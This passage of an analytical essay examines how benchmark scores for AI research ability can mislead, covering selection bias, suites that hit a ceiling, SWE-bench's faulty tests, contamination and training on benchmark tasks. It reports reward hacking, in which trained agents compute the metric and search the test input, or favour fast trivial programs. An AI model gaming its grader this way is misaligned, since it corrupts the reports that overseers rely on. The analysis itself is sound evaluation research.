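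If the error bars are the usual 95% intervals, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 points. A rough calculation, without the simulations, then puts the highest-rated of 27 identical models about 20 points above its true level.

None of this shows that anyone does the same with research suites, but it would be easier there. Chatbot Arena had its own record of the private variants, whereas a laboratory can run MLE-bench on its own machines as often as it likes without anyone else knowing how many attempts it made.

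AI systems that improve themselves make this kind of selection automatically. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, tested them on a set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 test questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on questions the loop had never used. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A laboratory could overestimate progress in the same way, on a larger scale, if it judged an automated researcher by the gains recorded in the researcher's own logs.

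### What a retest removes

On average, the winner's score exceeds its true value by the amount in the formula. Picking the lowest scorer instead reverses the sign of this error. A company that tests twenty checkpoints for a dangerous ability and releases the one that scores lowest should expect that score to understate the ability by the same 4.7 points as in the example.

The size of the gap depends on which models evaluators used to estimate f, the old relation between score and ability. For simplicity, take the true suite score as the ability. If evaluators had estimated f from checkpoints like these, with one test each, there would be no gap on average. But they would more likely use models from many companies, whose true scores vary much more. Suppose those scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the same average as the checkpoints. The fraction is then 225/234, or 0.96, so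 f treats almost all of the winner's lead as real. It predicts a lead of 6.5 points when the true lead is 2.1, and the gap is plus 4.4 points.

The remedy is to test the winner again and report only the second result. Luck in the first test helped the checkpoint win but doesn't affect the second test, so the second result will average 2.1 points above the mean. The new result is still noisy. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and last versions of the instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but single estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points.

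Retesting on the same tasks removes the luck of the run but not the luck of which tasks were chosen, because a checkpoint that happened to learn a trick useful on those tasks will still benefit from it. A fresh suite, with new tasks of the same kind, removes both.

Neither kind of retest removes a lasting mismatch between the tasks and research. Suppose that half of the variance in the checkpoints' true scores comes from research ability and half from a knack for Kaggle-style problems that doesn't help elsewhere. The winner's true lead of 2.1 points is then about one point of research ability and one point of knack, so its first score overstates its research ability by 5.7 points. A retest removes 4.7 of those points, but more retests won't remove the last one. Retesting may even make people more confident in a score that is still wrong, because it now looks properly checked.

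*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case of this outside AI. A decision-maker uses a wrong but seemingly accurate model to choose a treatment. Half of a randomised dataset is used to make the choice and the other half to check it. The model predicts a result about as good as the best achievable one, but the treatment achieves nothing. Splitting the data doesn't help because both halves come from the situation before the choice.

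### Is the top scorer still the best choice?

In the simple model, the highest scorer is still the best choice, which is why Garrabrant advises picking it. The formula's fraction is positive and the same for every candidate, so a higher score always means a higher expected G. Shrinkage changes how good the laboratory should expect its winner to be, but not how the candidates rank.

This assumes that every candidate had the same amount of testing. When some had more, a checkpoint with a lower score can be the better choice. A checkpoint that averaged 5 points above the mean over four tests has an expected true lead of 3.2 points, while one that scored 7 points above in a single test has an expected lead of only 2.2.

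It also assumes that the laboratory has to pick one of the candidates. In Hu and Tang's loops, after the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of the proposed versions were improvements. When most proposals are harmful, the best-looking one may be worse than the current version. If all of them are slightly and equally harmful, a loop that keeps every apparent winner gets steadily worse while reporting a gain each time. Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a change, but these did not beat the simple rule over whole runs.

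The result can fail entirely when the noise doesn't follow a bell curve. Some errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) considered what happens when only candidates scoring above a threshold are accepted and the threshold keeps rising, assuming that the error is independent of the true value. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the accepted candidates rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value falls back to the average of all candidates, so extreme selection does no better than picking at random. This happens because an extremely high score is then usually due to a very large error rather than a high true value.

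The checkpoint example shows how this could happen on a real suite. Suppose a grader bug adds 30 points in one test out of a hundred. A checkpoint that scores 30 points above average almost certainly hit the bug, because ability and ordinary luck would practically never take it that far, so the best guess is that it's an average checkpoint. A checkpoint that scores 7 points above average probably didn't hit the bug and is truly about 2 points better than average, so the laboratory should choose that one. This error isn't strictly heavy-tailed, since it can't go much beyond 30 points, but it has the same effect over the range that matters.

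Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso note that bounding the reward prevents the catastrophic version. Most research suites report percentages, so their scores are bounded, but the grader bug can still inflate a score without pushing it past 100%. The researchers also tested two reward models, which are programs trained to rate a language model's answers, and found them consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring about reward models but weak evidence about task suites. The theorem about light tails also requires errors to be independent of the true value, and they think real errors probably are not.

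Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from related mathematical results. When the goal has a heavier tail than the error, selection stays useful. As the error's tail gets heavier, the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates falls to zero and then turns negative, so more optimisation does harm. They argue that developers can't know in advance which case they are in, that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that optimisation of such systems should therefore be limited.

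This seems too pessimistic for test noise. A laboratory can run one checkpoint two hundred times and see whether a few scores are far from the rest, which gives a fair idea of the error's tail. The argument is stronger for the lasting mismatch, which repeated runs can't reveal. The theorems also cover only particular families of distributions, so they can't show which case is the default.

There is some evidence that the bell-curve model also applies beyond picking from a list. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, optimised a language model's answers against reward models trained on up to 300,000 comparisons between answers. The true improvement grew roughly as if the process were using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a bell curve, and that law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. More optimisation helped only up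 to a point set by the amount of comparison data.

In the 2022 reward-model experiments, the true reward rose at first and then dropped while the measured reward kept climbing. The drop can't be explained by regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise alone, which never makes the true value fall as the score rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* concludes that either the noise breaks the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart failure is at work, and it considers extremal Goodhart the main cause.

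## Extremal Goodhart: scores outside the range where they were checked

More testing reduces regressional error but not extremal error. A laboratory could measure a model's suite score perfectly and still misjudge its research ability, because nobody has compared a score that high with real research. Optimisation makes this likely because developers push each new model's score above the last one's. The newest scores matter most, and they are the furthest from any that were compared with real research.

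### How a relation fails outside its range

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of extremal Goodhart. In one, model insufficiency, a single law relates the score to the goal throughout, but people know only a simple approximation fitted to ordinary cases. For example, a straight line may fit a gentle curve well as long as the curve's higher-order terms stay small. Selecting for high scores leads towards the region where those terms are large.

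Take the laboratory from the earlier example, whose researchers accepted a share of real projects equal to half the suite score. Suppose that it had only compared models scoring 40% or less, and that the true relation, with both quantities in per cent, is slightly curved:

accepted share = 0.55 · S − 0.0025 · S²

At a score of 20%, this curve gives 10%, which is half. At 40% it gives 18% instead of 20%, a difference that would be too small to detect given the noise in judging real projects. But at 80% it gives 28%, where the rule of one half predicts 40%, so the gap is plus 12 points. A curve that bends the other way, 0.45 · S + 0.0025 · S², fits the low scores equally well and gives 52% at a score of 80%, a gap of minus 12 points. The laboratory can't tell from its low-scoring models which curve is correct.

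In a change of regime, people may have learned the correct relation between measure and goal for the range they saw, but a different one holds past some threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant write the goal as M + x when the measure M is at or below the threshold a, and M + y when it is above. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design speed. A gauge built for winds of up to 100 km/h might show 110 in a wind of 150. An engineer who used old records to predict storm damage from that reading would expect far too little damage.

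In another of their examples, the gauge works properly, but the relation between wind speed and height is different above the atmospheric boundary layer, the part of the atmosphere nearest the ground. Both problems can affect a task suite. If the suite runs out of hard tasks, its score stops rising while models keep improving. If research that takes months requires abilities that short tasks never test, a model can get a high score without having them.

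### Short tasks and long research

METR's RE-Bench, a suite of seven research-engineering problems, gave an early example of a comparison that reverses outside the range where it was checked. *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, reports that in the 2024 results the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when given two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the AI systems when given 32. Someone who saw only the two-hour results would have concluded that agents were already much better research engineers than people.

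Those agents are now two years out of date, and the point where people overtake agents has probably moved. METR has since made a similar comparison using money, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget below which an agent achieves more improvement than a person for the same cost, and above which it achieves less.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR estimated that each 1% speed-up had taken about 16 hours of human work and cost about $2,500, though it stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. Six AI models started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1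 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and the top figure would pay for 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour.

The speedrun still has an automatic score, which most research lacks. The best public figures for real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's suite implies much longer horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on that suite in February, and a model with that horizon should pass well over half of all six-hour tasks.

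If we treat OpenAI's groups as tasks of three and six hours and draw METR's curve through the two points, we get a rough 50% horizon of 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October, which is a doubling time of about five months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of roughly four months for the horizons that METR measures. So METR's suite may overstate the length of the tasks agents can do at work but still be about right on how fast that length is growing.

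Part of the difference in level may come from whose working time each organisation measures. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and its contractors took at least five times as long as maintainers on METR's own code changes. Twelve hours divided by five is 2.4 hours, close to the October figure. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the models came from different companies and the two organisations may judge success differently.

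*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reads OpenAI's data more pessimistically, arguing that benchmark trends dramatically overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do, and that the gap is growing. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The 80% horizon on the rough curve also grows slowly, from about 13 minutes in March to 17 in October, although these values come from extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in OpenAI's figures. Agents seem to have improved mainly on tasks they used to fail almost every time, without becoming reliable on easier ones. The 80% figure matters more to a laboratory that wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

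Work can also be hard for reasons other than length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks leave out much of what makes real work difficult, and cites METR's own list of differences. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource and rarely punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace much human work. That seems too strong, because success on OpenAI's real tasks also rose quickly. But the differences suggest that a suite could add longer tasks of the same kind and still fail to predict how well agents do long research.

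Research that takes months is even further from the tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task. It describes a typical long task as more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts. Suppose a three-month project has 60 daily steps, and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If it couldn't repair any mistakes, the project would succeed 55% of the time. At 95% per step, it would succeed less than 5% of the time. An agent that noticed and repaired its mistakes would do far better, but one-day tasks don't show how well it would catch and fix them over three months.

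Anthropic gives a reason for more confidence in scores on short tasks. It argues that most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, months of research may be mostly a series of short, checkable cycles, which agents already handle well.

Its main example supports this only partly. Anthropic gave a team of agents the open safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap between a known floor and a known ceiling that was recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week, and the agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents' small-scale score therefore overstated what their method could do at production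 scale.

Evidence on judgement is mixed too. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had followed an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would do next. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the 64% figure is weak evidence of how the model would do over a whole project, where researchers make both good and bad choices.

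METR added tasks that need judgement to its evaluations in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. But the models kept improving exponentially on some other abilities. If evaluators had inferred the models' judgement from those gains, they would have overestimated it.

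### What a 52-fold speed-up measures

Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

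Converting the model's 52x speed-up into hours of human work depends entirely on what one assumes about speed-ups beyond 4x, which the researcher reached in four to eight hours. The two scores also don't show that the model is thirteen times as good as the researcher. If the speed-up grows in proportion to the time spent, 52x would take a person 52 to 104 hours. If every doubling takes equally long, 52x would take 11 to 23 hours, because it is about 5.7 doublings and the researcher's 4x is two. Both rules agree with Anthropic's human figure but differ by a factor of more than four at 52x, which is a simple case of model insufficiency. A person might also run out of ideas at 10x and never reach 52x.

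In a footnote, Anthropic similarly warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that people shouldn't read it as a real-world training speed-up. It considers like-for-like comparisons more informative, whether between models or with a person on the same task.

The NanoGPT results suggest how much that room matters. The code given to the agents was already the project's 78th record, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, compared with the 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's test. The two tests used different programs and different models, so the starting code can't explain all of the difference, but the gap is so large that it probably explains most of it. Experts have worked on a laboratory's main training code for years, so it may be closer to the speedrun code than to the starting code in Anthropic's test.

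This kind of optimisation is also only a small part of research. Even if researchers spent half their time on it and an agent started doing it instantly, their work as a whole would go only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Anthropic makes the same general point, citing Amdahl's law, and says that reviewing code has already become a bottleneck for its staff.

The one outside estimate of the overall effect comes from METR. Newsroom America reports that a METR study in November 2026 found that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. This is a weak check on the 52x figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.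 But nothing public suggests an overall acceleration anywhere near 52-fold.

The speed-up test could eventually fail in the other direction, by missing improvements. A program has to do some minimum amount of computation, which limits how fast it can run. Once models write programs close to that limit, a much better model would score about the same as its predecessor.

### Where METR's suite runs out of long tasks

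Time horizons are already near such a limit. METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. Anthropic reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR can measure without new tasks.

The limit comes from how METR calculates a horizon, which is the point on a fitted curve where the success rate drops to one half. To locate that point, the suite must include enough tasks the model fails. Suppose β, which sets how steeply the curve falls, is 0.7, with natural logarithms. A model with a 16-hour horizon passes half of the 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 64-hour horizon passes about 73% of them. If a suite had five 16-hour tasks, the two models would pass 2.5 and 3.6 of them on average, so one task passed by luck could hide the fourfold difference in horizon. Shorter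 tasks separate the models less well, because at four hours the expected success rates are 73% and 87%.

Running each task more often has limited value. METR runs each task six times, and the outcomes for a given task tend to agree. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. More runs would measure the success rate on the mixed tasks more precisely but wouldn't show how the model would do on long tasks that aren't in the suite.

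The uncertainty is mostly on the upper side. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so METR had little evidence about where it would start to fail. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

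With an interval like this, the central estimate could be too high as well as too low, since a horizon of 5 hours would also fit the evidence. The lag arises when people use the measurement as a warning. If one model has a true horizon of 20 hours and its successor has one of 100, METR can honestly report "at least 16 hours" for both. Anyone who reads both reports as 16 hours would miss a fivefold improvement.

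Something similar happened earlier, when METR moved to a larger suite in January 2026. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR also revised the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The old suite seems to have made strong models look weaker and weak models look stronger. This is what one would expect from a suite with too few hard tasks, but each horizon has wide error bars, and the change of testing software may have contributed.

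METR's curve also has a problem even within the range it covers, because it assumes that multiplying the human time by a given factor always makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption by fitting a more flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's curve also predicted results better in cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest.

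By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, mostly through the flat region. A year later GPT-5.2 reached about 6 hours, a ninefold rise. If Fithian is right, the later rise was harder to achieve than the earlier one, yet it took only a little over half as long. METR's chart would then understate how much faster models have improved recently on tasks of this kind, though it would not necessarily understate their progress in research.

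METR has tried to extend the range. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks should raise the limit, but they are expensive to calibrate. At $150 an hour, timing one person on a three-month task of about 500 hours would cost $75,000, and one person's time is a poor estimate of the typical time. If METR has to use estimated lengths instead, its range will be wider but less certain.

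### Faulty tests and the ceiling on SWE-bench

Some suites run out of useful tasks well before models reach a perfect score. SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and a bug report, and checks its fix with hidden tests. CORE-Bench asks a model to reproduce published results using the papers' code and data. According to Anthropic, models went from low single digits to saturation on SWE-bench in two years, and from about 20% to saturation on CORE-Bench in fifteen months. Anthropic adds in a footnote that benchmarks often saturate below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have no solution.

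OpenAI measured the size of this effect on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 problems human experts had already screened for such faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82.

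About 49 of the 82 problems had tests that required a particular implementation. In one, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. About 26 had tests for features that the description leaves out. One of these came from a code change that fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three although the description covers only one. The remaining seven or so had other faults.

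If a solver with no knowledge of the answers passed every sound problem and none of the 82 faulty ones, it would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. OpenAI calls the faulty problems extremely difficult or impossible, so a good solver might guess what the tests require in some of them. Passing one in five would add about 16 problems and bring the score to roughly 87%. The audit may also have missed faults among the other 56 problems it examined, which would lower the maximum score. The 362 problems outside the audit should make little difference, because o3 consistently solved them. The maximum score for a solver without the answers is therefore probably in the mid-80s.

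The faulty tests were there from the start and lowered weak and strong models' scores in roughly the same proportion, so a relation between score and ability fitted at low scores would already allow for them. The extremal failure comes only when a model has solved nearly all the sound problems. The record of 80.9% was about 13 problems short of the 83.6% ceiling, and once a model reached that ceiling, further improvement would not raise its score. An observer could mistake this limit of the suite for a slowdown in AI coding.

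In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it later audited that suite too. NeuronFeed reports that about 30% of the 731 public tasks had breaking faults. A clean solver that failed all of them would score at most about 70%. The true ceiling could be higher, because overly strict tests are only one of the four kinds of fault in the audit. A solver might pass some faulty tasks, and overly lenient tests would raise scores. Still, switching to a newer suite evidently doesn't remove the problem.

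Scores well above the ceiling need another explanation. A model scoring 95% on SWE-bench Verified would have to pass at least 57 of the 82 faulty problems. It might be unusually good at guessing what a project's maintainers would have done, or the faulty problems might be easier than OpenAI's reviewers thought. Or it might have seen the answers in training, which would be a causal failure rather than an extremal one.

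OpenAI found evidence that models had been exposed to the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the problem statement didn't clearly specify, and the model recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over as many as 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. These results show that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't show how many points this added to the models' scores.

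With both faults present, the same score can understate one model's ability and overstate another's. Suppose two models each pass 404 problems, or about 81%. The first passes only sound problems, so it solves 97% of the 418 sound problems. The second has memorized the answers to 31 faulty problems and solves 373 sound ones, or 89%. The first is close to the ceiling and may be much better than its score can show, while the second has gained six points from material it had already seen.

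## Causal Goodhart: training on the tasks instead of on research

The simplest case of causal Goodhart is a model that saw a suite's answers in training and so scores higher without being any better at research. In 2017, Garrabrant wrote in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that he could not think of a good AI example, and that AI systems could easily avoid such errors wherever the problem came up. Laboratories that train models find these errors harder to avoid than he expected, because the same training may both inflate a score and build the ability the score is meant to measure.

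### What the laboratory changes

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three causal structures, in which the regulator acts on a shared cause of the score and the goal, an intermediate step between them, or the score itself.

Skill at writing and debugging training code is a shared cause of a model's MLE-bench score and its usefulness to a researcher, so reinforcement learning on many coding tasks should raise both. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated scores. If the teacher trains general test-taking skills, the remaining differences between students come from other things, and the correlation between the tests will probably fall. They say this doesn't make the overall outcome worse, although optimizing the measure further may achieve less.

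A scaffold built for one task format acts on an intermediate step between a model's ability and its score. A capable model does well on a Kaggle task partly because it decides what to try next, keeps its best version and notices when it has stopped improving. AIDE, the scaffold with which GPT-4o did best on MLE-bench, handles much of this for the model, so the score rises and depends less on whether the model could have organised the work itself. The improvement is useful if the laboratory can run the same scaffold on its own research, but a scaffold that works by searching for higher scores has little to guide it when a research question has no score.

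Running the same system on more than one format is a partial check. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* tests a system called AiScientist on PaperBench's replication tasks and on a lighter version of MLE-bench. A scaffold that helps on both is less likely to exploit the quirks of one, although both suites give the system a target that someone else chose.

A laboratory can also train the model to suit the scaffold. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company General Reasoning that works as an organisation of agents. A chief-executive agent hires up to eight specialists, which share files and a message board. The model did better with eight specialists than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with an average gain of 3.6 points. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which started from the same base model but had different later training, did worse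 with the specialists on 12 of the 16, with an average loss of 2.7 points. The team suggests that Nemotron may have struggled because the scaffold was unfamiliar, rather than because it is worse at co-ordination in general. If so, an evaluator who used this scaffold for every model would overstate Avalon's lead and understate what Nemotron can do.

Finally, training data that contains the test tasks or their solutions can raise the score directly, as a teacher does by changing the grades. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early case in which GPT-4 solved ten of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest website, but none of ten recent ones. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found similar signs that newer models had seen its tasks or their solutions.

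### When the correlation falls

An invented example shows how differently these interventions behave. Suppose that a model's score depends on its engineering skill and a knack for the particular suite, and that its research ability depends on the same skill and on its judgement about what is worth doing:

score = skill + knack

research = skill + judgement

Across models, skill has a variance of 1, and the knack and judgement each have a variance of 0.25. All three are independent and average zero. The score and research ability share only skill, so their covariance is 1. Each has a variance of 1.25, so their correlation is 1/1.25, or 0.80. The old relation f therefore predicts a research ability of 0.8 times the score.

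Now suppose that every laboratory trains hard on coding and raises its model's skill to about 3, leaving a variance of only 0.1 between models. The covariance falls to 0.1 and each variance to 0.35, so the correlation drops to about 0.29. If the models' skills ran from −2 to 2 before the training, nearly all of them now lie between 2.4 and 3.6. Even the previously strongest model has improved, and since judgement hasn't changed, every model is better at research than before. Someone who watched only the correlation might miss this and conclude that the suite had stopped working. The correlation fell because the models became alike in skill, which is the one thing that affects both score and research. The remaining differences between models are mostly due to knack on the suite and to judgement in research.

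The score slightly understates this progress. The average score rose by 3, and the old relation predicts a research gain of 2.4 from that rise, but the actual gain was 3. The prediction is too low because under the old relation a fifth of any lead on the suite is knack, and this gain was all skill.

Suppose instead that the laboratories train only the knack, some much more than others, so that its variance grows to 2. The score's variance is now 3, and its correlation with research falls to 1/√(3 × 1.25), or about 0.52. If the knack rose by 2 points on average, the old relation would predict an average research gain of 1.6 points, although research had not improved. If every laboratory raised the knack by exactly 3 points, the correlation would stay at 0.80 and the models would keep their ranking, but the old relation would overstate each model's research performance by 2.4 points more than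 before.

| What the laboratories do | Correlation | Rise in average score | Predicted research gain | Actual research gain | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All push skill to about 3 | 0.29 | 3 | 2.4 | 3 | −0.6 |
| Train the knack by differing amounts | 0.52 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 | +1.6 |
| All raise the knack by 3 | 0.80 | 3 | 2.4 | 0 | +2.4 |

The correlation is lowest in the only case where research really improved, and it doesn't change in the case where scores overstate progress the most. So an evaluator can't find a causal gap just by checking whether today's high scorers are also today's better researchers. That check does help someone who wants to pick the best model, and the second row is bad news for them. An evaluator who wants a warning of a causal gap needs to compare models' real research before and after the training.

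### What developers train on

Most of this training happens in private. Barber and Denain's article in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI draws on interviews with 18 people at frontier laboratories, newer AI companies and startups that sell training environments. An environment, like a benchmark, consists of a setting for the model to act in, some tasks and a grader. An employee of one startup estimated that customers want environments for training 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking. Another interviewee thought that the people best at making training tasks are probably those who create benchmarks that get used. If so, training tasks will come to resemble test tasks even if nobody copies a test.

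Some training environments cover AI research. Barber and Denain list expertise in fields like AI research as one reason laboratories build environments instead of buying them. Prime Intellect pays bounties for new environments, which have included NanoGPT speedrun tasks and environments based on prominent benchmarks. The interviews don't identify any frontier laboratory that has trained on a named research suite such as MLE-bench or PaperBench. But such training would be unlikely to come up, since laboratories like to keep their training priorities confidential and sellers often don't know how customers use their products. Anthropic has told METR that it did not train on METR's public tasks.

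Academics have openly trained models on benchmark tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, separately on each of 12 MLE-bench competitions. The reward was the grader's score on the competition's test data. Each run took one to three days on eight graphics processors. After training, the best of 128 attempts beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model running in AIDE, by an average of 22% across the 12 tasks. On a leaf-classification task, the small model's error fell from 0.884 to 0.124, compared with 0.436 for Claude.

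The team offers this as evidence about where to use computing power, which is a sensible use of the comparison. It would be very misleading as a research-automation score, because it would rank a small model with days of practice on one leaf dataset above Claude, and few people would call that model the better engineer. The team also chose only competitions where the small model could already produce a valid entry, since otherwise it would have had nothing to learn from.

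Their early attempts show how easily a model can learn to score well without learning the intended skill. On a task about finding the words that carry a tweet's sentiment, the model learned to write code that calculated the competition's metric and searched the test input for the best phrase, without using any machine learning. On another task, it settled on very simple programs that finished in under a second, because fast programs returned their results sooner and so had more influence on the training. The team fixed this by giving slower programs' results proportionally more weight.

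*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to MLE-bench tasks and to the NanoGPT speedrun. In the speedrun, the reward depended on how quickly a small language model reached a target loss. The agent proposed changes and a separate frontier model wrote the code. One of the agent's edits added a custom GPU routine, compiled part of the program and warmed up the learning rate. Engineers make the same changes in real training code, so, unlike the trick with the tweets, some of what the agent learned could be useful elsewhere.

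Avalon-M1 is the clearest case of a company describing its training tasks. General Reasoning trained the model in 147 environments and built most of them itself, mainly for quantitative finance, scientific research and machine learning. One of the environments is KellyBench, a betting test on which the company also reports results. A single Avalon agent lost about 4% of its money on the test, and Nemotron 3 Super lost 99%. The company leaves KellyBench out of its 16-benchmark average. General Reasoning has therefore confirmed training on a benchmark that it also reports, but the benchmark tests betting rather than research, and the company describes its model as well behind the frontier.

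The need for a grader also limits what training can teach. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model passes at least 2% or 3% of the time, with graders that it can't fool. One of them said that many programs may pass the same tests, and the tests don't reward the better-designed ones. A model's choice of research question would be even harder to grade. This is why the example above kept judgement fixed while skill and the knack grew.

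### Specialising without a leak

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that keeping the test questions secret is not enough to solve this problem. According to the paper, the problem persists "even with perfect contamination controls", because a developer who knows what type of task the evaluator uses can specialise in it without seeing a single question. In the paper's model, a score on a task can mean the true average over all possible questions of that type, so the problem doesn't depend on memorising particular questions.

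They set the problem up as a game. The evaluator announces a scoring rule and a way of choosing tasks, the developer picks a model, and then the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score. The developer wants a high score. The evaluator wants the model to do well on all the tasks that matter in the world, weighted by how often they come up, but knows only some of them.

Their first theorem is that for any fixed, published list of tasks that leaves something out, there is a possible world in which the developer's best choice is not the best model for society. They prove this by adding one unlisted task on which another model does well enough to outweigh everything on the list. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't measure how much is lost on an actual suite. For research automation, the loss would depend on how much the unlisted abilities, such as choosing questions, matter to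 the work.

Their remedy is for the evaluator to draw tasks at random from a private set. The developer's best response is then to do well on average over the tasks it thinks might come up. If it believes that everything society cares about could be tested, in roughly the right proportions, it has reason to train broadly. The loss to society is at most

4 · B · TV(μ, π)

where B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task, μ is the true importance of each task, and π is the developer's belief about what the evaluator will draw. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The loss can't exceed B in any case, so the formula guarantees something only when the distance is below a quarter.

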